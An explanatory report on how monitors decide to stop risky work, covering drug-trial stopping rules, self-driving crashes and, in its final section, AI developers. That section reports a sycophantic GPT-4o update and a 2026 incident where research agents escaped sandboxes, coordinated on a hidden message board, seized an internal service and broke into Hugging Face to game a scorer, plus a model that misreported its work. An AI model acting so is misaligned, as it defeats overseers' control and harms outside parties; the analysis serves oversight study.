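A monitoring committee that checks trial data too often can be misled by chance. *Responsibilities weigh heavily on DSMBs* (PharmaTimes, 2007) reports on a medical journal editorial about torcetrapib that described the "narrow line" such committees walk. Stopping a trial too soon may mean abandoning a good drug because of a few deaths that occurred by chance, but more patients may die if the committee waits too long.

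If a drug has no effect, a statistical test at the 5 percent level will still give a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If a committee runs the test at five evenly spaced points in a trial and stops the first time it finds a difference, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 percent. Five tests on separate sets of patients would raise it to 23 percent (1 − 0.95^5). The chance is lower in a single trial because each test includes the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

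Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence in early analyses. Under the Haybittle-Peto rule, the committee stops the trial early only if a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 0.1 percent of the time. The O'Brien-Fleming rule starts out far stricter and relaxes as data accumulate.

| Look | Share of data collected | No correction | Haybittle-Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
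|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 5 (final) | 100% | 5% | 5% | 4.1% |
| Chance of a false alarm overall | | 14% | at most 5.4% | 5% |

With either rule, the final test uses a threshold close to the usual 5 percent, so the trial loses little power to detect a real effect. Some trial statisticians think even the 2.3 percent threshold at the fourth look is too lenient to justify stopping a trial early on the grounds that the drug works, because the result is supposed to change how doctors treat everyone with the disease.

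Committees often need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and the torcetrapib trial shows why. If the drug had made no difference, each of the 133 deaths would have been about equally likely to occur in either group. The difference of 31 deaths, divided by the square root of 133, is 2.7 standard errors, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance a little less than 1 percent of the time. That is fairly strong evidence, but it doesn't meet the Haybittle-Peto limit of 0.1 percent.

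If the committee had applied that limit to harm, and the deaths had continued to split in the same proportion, it would have had to wait for about 200 deaths. Of the 66 additional deaths, about 41 would have been in the torcetrapib group and 25 in the other, an excess of about 16 deaths. The firmer proof would have been of no use, because a drug that is probably killing patients is already unacceptable. A committee protecting patients does not have to prove beyond doubt that a drug is dangerous, even though a company has to show that the drug works in order to sell it.

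The looser limit means that more trials will stop because of bad luck, and future patients will lose some drugs that would have helped them. Some treatments, such as surgery, are also often risky at first and beneficial later, so an early excess of deaths can reverse. Committees therefore treat the limits as guidelines. They consider whether different kinds of harm show the same trend, as heart failure and deaths did with torcetrapib, and whether there is a plausible mechanism. They may also stop a trial before it reaches any limit, since waiting for one while several measures were getting worse would be using the rule as an excuse to continue.

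A limit set in advance also helps when reviews are frequent, because it gives members a fixed standard for judging each new imbalance. Without one, members who see the figures every month might compare each imbalance with the last and get used to it, as NASA's reviewers did with damaged seals.

### Progress-seeking and truth-seeking

Project teams and managers, rather than monitoring committees, make most decisions to continue with a drug, and they make them between trials. Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015) argue in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* that drug companies reward these people more for progress-seeking, which means trying to get a drug into the next trial, than for truth-seeking, which means trying to find out as early as possible whether the drug works.

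A team's interests can conflict with the company's. Suppose a drug has a 20 percent chance of working and the next trial costs $25 million. A $1 million laboratory test would detect half of the drugs that don't work and would never reject one that does. The test has a 40 percent chance of ending the project (half of 80 percent), so it saves the company an average of $10 million in trial costs. But if the team gets a bonus for starting the trial, the test cuts its chance of the bonus from 100 to 60 percent. The team can act against the company's interests just by deciding that the test is unnecessary, without lying or misreading any data.

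People who know the industry make this argument, but they do not measure how many projects continue for this reason. It is consistent with the finding by Da Rin and colleagues that managers moved less promising drugs into trials once their pay depended on progress. Rewarding people only for ending projects would also cause problems, because the company would soon have nothing to sell. Many successful drugs looked doubtful at some stage and needed someone to keep arguing for them.

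AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug company, tried to change these habits after a poor run from 2005 to 2010. From 2011 it judged projects using its "5R" framework: the right target in the body, the right tissue, the right safety, the right patient and the right commercial potential. The company meant to make teams show, for example, that their drug reached the relevant tissue, and to encourage people to report bad results. *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (2018), by AstraZeneca scientists, reports that the share of drug candidates that made it from nomination through the last stage of trials rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016.

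The company needed about 25 candidates for each success at the old rate and about five at the new one. The change looks smaller stage by stage. A candidate has to get through preclinical work and three phases of trials, so an average success rate of 45 percent per stage gives 4 percent overall, and 66 percent gives 19 percent.

The comparison is weak evidence that the framework caused the improvement. AstraZeneca reformed after an unusually bad period, and a company in that position would probably have done somewhat better anyway. The company had no comparison group that kept the old system, and its own scientists were reporting on the reform. Drugs usually take more than five years to go from nomination to the end of the last trials, so many of those that finished between 2012 and 2016 must have been chosen before the reform began. The framework could have led the company to drop weak ones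 sooner, but it could not have affected their selection. Like the cautious company in the earlier example, AstraZeneca may also have raised its success rate partly by dropping drugs that would have worked.

### What other technologies can borrow

Companies in any industry can separate the people who see the evidence from the people who have promised a result, decide before a launch which events will stop the work, and set a lower standard of proof for harm than for success. The main requirement is that executives give the outside group that reviews the evidence complete data and regular meetings, so that it doesn't depend on a project team to report problems.

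The statistical methods are much harder to transfer to other technologies. Torcetrapib's monitors could detect four extra deaths per 1,000 patients because they had a randomly assigned control group and because everyone agreed on what counted as a death. Without the control group, they would have known only that 82 of some 7,500 people at high risk of heart disease had died, and they would have had no reliable way to estimate how many deaths to expect. Developers of other technologies seldom assign their product to users at random. They have to compare the product with an older system, or its users with people who differ from them in other ways, and the error in that comparison could be larger than a difference as small as torcetrapib's.

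Some harms are so unusual that a control group adds little. Radiation burns as severe as those in the Therac-25 accidents have few other possible causes, and the investigators lacked a way to bring the reports together. For such harms, a shared register of incidents may be more valuable than any stopping boundary. The Therac-25 users eventually formed their own group, and when they met with AECL and the regulators in March 1987, they agreed on a list of changes in one day.

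A trial also tests the same product from beginning to end. Torcetrapib's chemistry did not change during its trial, but a software company may release a new version every few weeks, and an AI developer may retrain a model after each incident. If the developer combines incidents from different versions, it may blame the new version for faults that have already been fixed. If it restarts the count with each version, it may never record enough incidents to reach a limit, much as AECL repeatedly concluded that its latest repair had worked. The developer should therefore restart the count only after it has shown that a repair worked.

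Many harms that worry AI developers are also difficult to count. Reviewers may disagree about whether a model deceived its user. If reported incidents rise from five one month to ten the next, the model could have become worse, more people could have used it, or the developer could have searched its records more carefully. A stopping rule based on the number of reports would discourage developers from looking for incidents. A rule based on severity avoids that problem because a single event of a specified kind would halt the work however many people were looking, as one unexplained hospital admission could have done in the Rennes trial.

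Physical backups may be the simplest safeguard to copy, because they work even when the people in charge misjudge the evidence. The Therac-20's circuits protected patients for years from an error that nobody had noticed. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the remaining hardware backups, so a software fault could disable the backup meant to protect against it.

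## Self-driving car programs after crashes and near misses

The Volvo cars that Uber used to test its self-driving software had built-in emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the software was driving. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. By then, Uber had removed or weakened several safeguards in its test program, each time for a practical reason.

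### Uber and its last safeguard

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the program in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. That left emergency braking to Uber's software. Uber worried that the software would brake hard for hazards that did not exist, so its engineers made it wait one second after detecting an emergency, to give it time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. If it could still prevent a crash after the wait, it braked, using at most about three quarters of the car's braking power. If it could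 not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

The design therefore depended on the person at the wheel. Until the fall of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then merged the two jobs, which let it put more cars on the road. It reasoned that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for the driver.

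Each of these decisions assumed that another safeguard would work. If the factory brakes, the driver and a second person each missed one hazard in 20, independently of each other, all three together would miss one in 8,000. With the driver alone, that would rise to one in 20.

Uber had evidence that the operators in its self-driving cars were not always watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on using phones, although supervisors seldom looked at the videos from inside the cars. It fired nine and retrained the other nine.

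The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and then it waited one second before reacting. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, while her phone streamed a television show. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Volvo later simulated how its factory system would have handled 20 variations of her path, assuming ideal sensors. The system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

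Uber's crash record, though it had looked reassuring, gave little evidence of what would happen when an operator looked away, because it measured the software and its operators together. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

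Five days before the fatal crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing group, warned executives and lawyers in an email that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Smart Cities Dive adds that operators were taking control every one to three miles, and that Miller listed several incidents Uber had not promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove on the sidewalk. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he proposed putting a second person back in each car. The Information, which published the email, checked its claims with current and former employees, according to Corbett's *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (2018).

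Miller's figure implies about a dozen damaged cars in one month, which is hard to reconcile with 37 incidents in a year and a half. He may have included minor scrapes and cars that people were driving manually. Five days is also too short to conclude that executives had rejected his advice. But adding a second operator required no new technology, and Uber had been using two operators only five months earlier.

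Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Each car again carried two people, and a camera alerted drivers who looked away. Uber had removed the one-second wait. It also left Volvo's braking on, which was possible because engineers had moved Uber's radars to a different frequency. The conflict that had justified switching off the factory brakes was real, but Uber solved it within nine months once the crash gave it a reason to. Uber also set up a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop. In December 2020 it sold the loss-making division to Aurora, another self-driving developer.

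The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Its report documents Uber's decisions in much more detail than its executives' beliefs. The executives may have come to see frequent damage as normal, or may have known the risk and wanted more cars on the road.

### Cruise and the "edge case"

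By the summer of 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had removed the safety drivers from many of its cars. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that San Francisco's emergency services had by then complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes. In August, California allowed Cruise to charge the public for driverless rides. A week later, one of its cars hit a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, injuring the car's passenger. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles told Cruise to reduce its fleet. Cruise complied but continued with plans to expand to Los Angeles and other cities.

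On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after side impacts, so the car moved off again after about a twentieth of a second and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

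Cruise later wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman disagrees. The woman entered the car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it, when it was traveling at 18.4 miles per hour. At that speed, a car braking as hard as it can on dry pavement stops in roughly 12.5 feet. That would have left the software about a third of a second to react, but it took about half a second. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman and Exponent can both be right, because a person needs a second or so to react. But human reaction time is a generous standard for self-driving cars, which developers promote partly by promising faster reactions. Koopman also notes that the car had sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 miles per hour while the woman was crossing its lane, although California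 law requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk.

The dragging is less disputed. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have found out what the car had hit before driving on. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have made its cars pull over quickly because of criticism for blocking traffic. If so, the company's response to its most visible incidents made a rarer one worse.

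The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's response to the crash, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities commission. At about midday on October 3, the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given its overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

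The overall record was poor evidence on this point because the crash had exposed a specific fault. A car could fail to recognize a person underneath it and drive on, and other cars in the fleet could do the same. Vogt was probably right that another such collision was unlikely within a few days, but a few days without robotaxis would have done the public very little harm. Cruise updated the software and recalled 950 cars in November.

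More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. The staff at those meetings planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging, and a bad internet connection disrupted the video in three of the meetings. A company lawyer preparing for one of the meetings had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Reporters saw only a shorter clip that did not show the dragging.

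The bad news had reached Cruise's top executives by early morning, so structural secrecy does not explain this. Communication failed between the company and its regulators, although Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, and San Francisco's police and fire officials saw it and discussed the dragging with Cruise. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, and it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward them. The engineer Dan Luu comments that such behavior is normal in technology companies, and probably more open than at most large ones, but clashes with the culture of safety-critical industries.

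Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports Cruise commissioned present the company as favorably as possible. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which wrote one of them, interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators. Later events support his caution. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

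The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, citing the car's behavior and the company's failure to disclose the second movement. Cruise then stopped its cars nationwide. Vogt and other executives left, and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce. Cruise later returned to some roads with safety drivers, but in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

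GM ended the Cruise robotaxi program despite an enormous sunk cost, perhaps because it had other uses for the money, like the executive with twenty projects whom Adner and Levinthal describe. GM gave commercial reasons, so the decision is weak evidence that owners will stop a project because it is dangerous. The crash may still have mattered, since it set Cruise back a year while Waymo kept expanding.

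### Waymo's good average and repeated faults

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the hardest of these programs to judge because its cars have a very good crash record but keep making certain kinds of mistakes.

Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent, according to the company's own analysis, reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, or roughly 0.7 per million miles compared with 3.8.

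An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, at 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. But an error would have to be very large to account for a threefold difference. The record is less informative about deaths because human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance, at the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

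Waymo has also issued several recalls. A software recall is a formal notice of a defect, and the company can usually fix the cars remotely, so a recall may be a sign of careful reporting. In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars that could run into gates, chains and similar barriers, after it had updated the software. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 that could drive past school buses stopped with their lights flashing. Austin's school district had reported repeated violations, including some after Waymo updated the software in November. In 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls on a single day, one without a fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

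California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, 2026. Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and one had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

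Within a week Waymo had also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these cities, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County as the areas where Waymo had allowed freeway driving. The freeway pause was the company's second of the year. Waymo kept its cars running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune.

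The 82 percent figure is an average, so it does not resolve the DMV's concern. If one mile in a thousand ran through a freeway construction zone, and Waymo's cars had ten times as many injury crashes there as human drivers, the overall reduction would still be about 81 percent. Citing the average to defend freeway driving would repeat the mistake Cruise's executives made when they decided not to ground their fleet.

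The average is much more relevant to whether Waymo should leave city streets, where its cars still drive. If the figures are right, moving its passengers to human-driven cars would cause about three extra injury crashes per million miles. The DMV's restriction avoids most of these extra crashes because it covers only freeways.

### What would count as learning

If Waymo is learning, its cars should make each error in a smaller share of the situations where it could occur. The number of incidents alone can be misleading because the fleet is growing. For example, if cars illegally pass ten stopped school buses in 5,000 encounters, and later ten in 20,000, the count is unchanged but the rate has fallen by three quarters. To show this, Waymo would have to publish how often its cars encounter stopped buses and lane closures, as well as how often they handle them incorrectly.

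When a fault returns after a repair, the company should be slower to lower its estimate of the risk again, as in the earlier example of repeated warnings. The clearest case is the school-bus violations that followed Waymo's update. The update may have prevented most violations and missed a few unusual ones. But Waymo may also have one underlying weakness in handling temporary changes to the normal rules of a road, such as those caused by stopped school buses, construction zones and police traffic breaks. If so, separate repairs for each situation could leave that weakness in place, as happened when the maker of the Therac-25 fixed one suspected cause after another.

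If Waymo were normalizing warning incidents, it would also tolerate more serious ones before pausing service. NASA accepted increasing damage to its O-rings, whereas Waymo paused freeway driving twice in a year, the second time without a crash. These pauses are evidence against normalization, but the DMV acted before the second one, so it is unclear whether Waymo would have paused anyway.

Waymo's decision to return to freeways should be more revealing. Waymo will have good evidence that the repair works if its cars can handle closures with layouts its engineers did not use when developing it. Restarting because a few months had passed without an embarrassing video, or to keep up with a competitor, would look more like normalization.

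### Tesla's moving date

Tesla has made optimistic commitments about driverless cars for a decade. In October 2016, chief executive Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. The next month Musk said the service could reach half the US population by the end of the year, but it did not. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without an employee in the car.

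Musk replaced each missed date with a new one and kept the plan. Postponing a launch is right when the cars are not ready, and the Austin service shows that the forecasts had some basis. But when a company can always reschedule, a missed date gives outsiders little idea whether the technology needs one more year or ten. Tesla would tell them more if it committed to a level of performance by a certain date and said what it would change about its approach if the cars fell short.

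### Who forced each revision

| Program | Revision | Who acted | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | Stopped all road testing | Uber, then Arizona's governor | A death |
| Uber, December 2020 | Sold the self-driving division | Uber | Continuing losses |
| Cruise, August 2023 | Reduced the fleet | California's DMV | Crash with a fire truck |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Stopped driverless cars in California, then everywhere | California's DMV, then Cruise | The dragging, and Cruise's failure to disclose it |
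| Cruise, December 2024 | Ended the robotaxi business | GM, its funder | High costs and competition |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Recalled cars over school buses | Waymo, during a federal investigation | Repeated violations in Austin |
| Waymo, earlier in 2026 | Paused freeway rides | Waymo | Safety problems on freeways |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Left California's freeways, then all others | California's DMV, then Waymo | Driving into construction zones |
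| Tesla, since 2017 | Moved its target dates | Tesla | Missed dates |

The table probably exaggerates the role of outsiders, because a company that delays a launch after a near miss may leave no public record. In the public revisions, the companies repaired software and changed procedures themselves, sometimes thoroughly. They were slower to take cars off the road. Uber did so only after a death, and Cruise only after a regulator intervened. Waymo's first freeway pause of 2026 is the main exception.

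No court forced any of these changes. The operator of the Uber car pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, five years after the crash, and Cruise was fined more than a year after its cars had stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise faced a fine of up to $1.5 million for omitting details of the crash and offered to pay $75,000. Neither amount would have mattered much to GM, whereas losing the permits stopped the cars immediately. The threat of lawsuits may still make companies more careful, but that effect is hard to observe.

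California's DMV could stop companies from operating driverless cars because they needed its permits. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test its cars, so the state had no opportunity to review the braking design or the switch to a single operator, and could intervene only after someone had died.

A regulator with the power to stop a program still needs to know what happened. The DMV took three weeks to suspend Cruise's permits, partly because its staff left the first meeting without understanding that the car had dragged a woman. Waymo had less control over the evidence in 2026, when a video of one of its cars trying to pass the Highway Patrol spread online.

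## What AI developers did after anomalous model behaviour

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, felt slightly off. The measurements looked good and users in small trials seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it, completing the release on Friday, April 25. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began restoring the old version the following Monday and finished about a day later.

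In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had been wrong to launch the model despite its testers' unease. That unease was the main warning, because none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured flattery. OpenAI had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like being agreed with, so a trial that measured whether users liked the model was likely to miss the flattery, or even to count it as an improvement.

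The update was easy for OpenAI to reverse because the old version still existed and people had been using it a few days earlier. Users also noticed the problem quickly and complained in public, which left little room to dispute it. Withdrawing one update among many did not cast doubt on any larger plan. The company could not undo the effects on people who had already followed the model's advice, but it could stop further harm within a day. OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as a reason to block future releases, even when it could not measure them well.

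Developers find it harder to reverse course when a model misbehaves during training or testing than after its release, because there may be no earlier version that does the same job and no users to complain.

### Eight weeks of signals at OpenAI

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It was also measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can attack a piece of software. The models ran as agents, working through long tasks on their own. Sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers, were supposed to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, away from one another. OpenAI left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products to find out what the models could do without them. This commitment was optimistic because the testing was safe only if the sandboxes worked.

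The table follows the technical report on the incident that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who knew | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave messages for one another and reach the internet without permission | One internal team | No halt that OpenAI reports |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to agents using an improvised message board | On-call responders | Let the evaluation run continue |
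| July 4–7 | Agents' activity causes an outage, and responders find that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Responders and security leaders, though the leaders did not know about the message board | Shut down and rebuild the service, then resume evaluations on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Agents reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | Evaluations continue |
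| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI, as a customer | Ask whether OpenAI's own data is affected |
| July 19–20 | A new monitoring alert leads to evidence that matches Hugging Face's | Security staff, then executives | Stop the evaluation and tell Hugging Face |
| July 21–25 | OpenAI's investigation continues | The whole company, then the public | Disclose the incident, shut down the related models and end training of the main one |

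OpenAI has not explained what the team that noticed the problem in May did about it, or whether anyone considered stopping. Continuing probably made the problem worse, because a model in training learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. The shuttle program had no equivalent, since an O-ring eroding on one flight did not make the next one more likely to erode. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards after probing systems they were not supposed to touch. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack. That model was in training while the message board and the internet access were available.

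The June 27 decision is easier to defend than it looks, because agents in an ExploitGym test are supposed to hack something, so a security alert may seem routine. But the test was safe only as long as the agents were isolated, and the responders had just learned that they were not. Agents had also taken control of the shared service the day before, though OpenAI did not discover this until July 5. Stopping one run would have done little harm. If an escape would do a hundred times as much harm as a delayed test, the highest acceptable probability of an escape is B/(B + L) = 1/101, or about 1 percent, where B is the harm from the delay and L is the harm from the escape.

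However, stopping that run would not by itself have prevented the attack, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from runs that started on July 7 or later. A halt in June would have helped only if someone had used it to find out what else the agents had been doing.

The July outage shows how little a halt can achieve on its own. OpenAI took the shared service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI had repaired a software flaw, but the agents still tended to look for flaws. The maker of the Therac-25 made a similar mistake when it changed one suspect switch. OpenAI had the authority to stop and used it, but it lacked a good test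 for deciding when to start again.

The discovery was partly luck. The alert on July 19 came from an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which were not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken longer to realize that it was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that a week had passed since the breach.

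OpenAI told the public the next day, and by July 23 staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of research models involved. But they found another version still running, which they shut down on July 29.

### Two pauses and a canceled release

OpenAI also stopped work that had not been involved in the attack. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) publicly disclosed the pause on August 18, describing it in the past tense. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also reported that its continuing monitoring of models' reasoning and actions took about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

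By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. It could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI came to this conclusion on the night of August 6 and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

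The Astra decision differs from those of May to July in two ways. First, OpenAI had written down the threshold before it had the test results, so nobody had to invent a standard while looking at a promising new model. Second, doubt was enough to trigger the precautions, because OpenAI tightened security when it could not show that Astra fell below the threshold. In the drone example, anyone who wanted to ground the fleet had to show that it was dangerous. Work on the OpenAI program could still continue if it met the new requirements.

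On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on August 28 and planned to release Astra soon, with limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI supported this decision with new tests. In one, it gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that had played a minor part in the Hugging Face attack, took the opportunity in 56 percent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had based the test on the incident it was trying to prevent, and a model can improve on a familiar problem without becoming more reliable elsewhere. A second test, set in ordinary office work, is therefore more informative. In that test, an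 automated reviewer refused Astra permission to do something, and Astra did not try to get around the refusal.

On September 20, another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, as it later reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Two months of work on isolation had left a gap, although the escape does not show that the tests of Astra were wrong.

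This was the same kind of signal that one team had seen in late May. OpenAI has not reported halting any work in response then, but in September it stopped its most advanced work for eleven days. Its response had become much stronger, whereas normalizing such escapes should have made it weaker. But the company was also under far more scrutiny by September. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that 15 states had told it to preserve its documents. The change could reflect what OpenAI had learned, its fear of regulators, or both.

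During the pause, OpenAI also canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October and was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model would not come out because it "didn't quite meet the bar," according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

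In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts and later withdrew it. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it acted before the public had the model. That looks like progress on its 2025 promise, but it doesn't test the hardest part, which is acting on a feeling that no measurement supports. The testers had only such a feeling about GPT-4o, while GPT-6.1 Astra had done badly on tests designed to catch the problem. Nobody outside the company knows whether a vague worry would now stop a release.

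The cancellation was also a smaller loss than it might seem, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A developer with several versions in progress can drop one fairly easily, like Adner and Levinthal's executive with twenty projects. Giving up the whole Astra line would have been much harder, and nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI considered it.

OpenAI made these decisions without a matching halt by its rivals, which is evidence against the simplest claim that competition keeps any company from stopping first. But its pauses were short and covered only part of its work, so it may have expected to lose little. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor its competitor Anthropic was stopping altogether.

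### What outsiders could check

Most of the evidence for this sequence comes from OpenAI. The main independent source is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For it, two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

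They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack was unnecessary.

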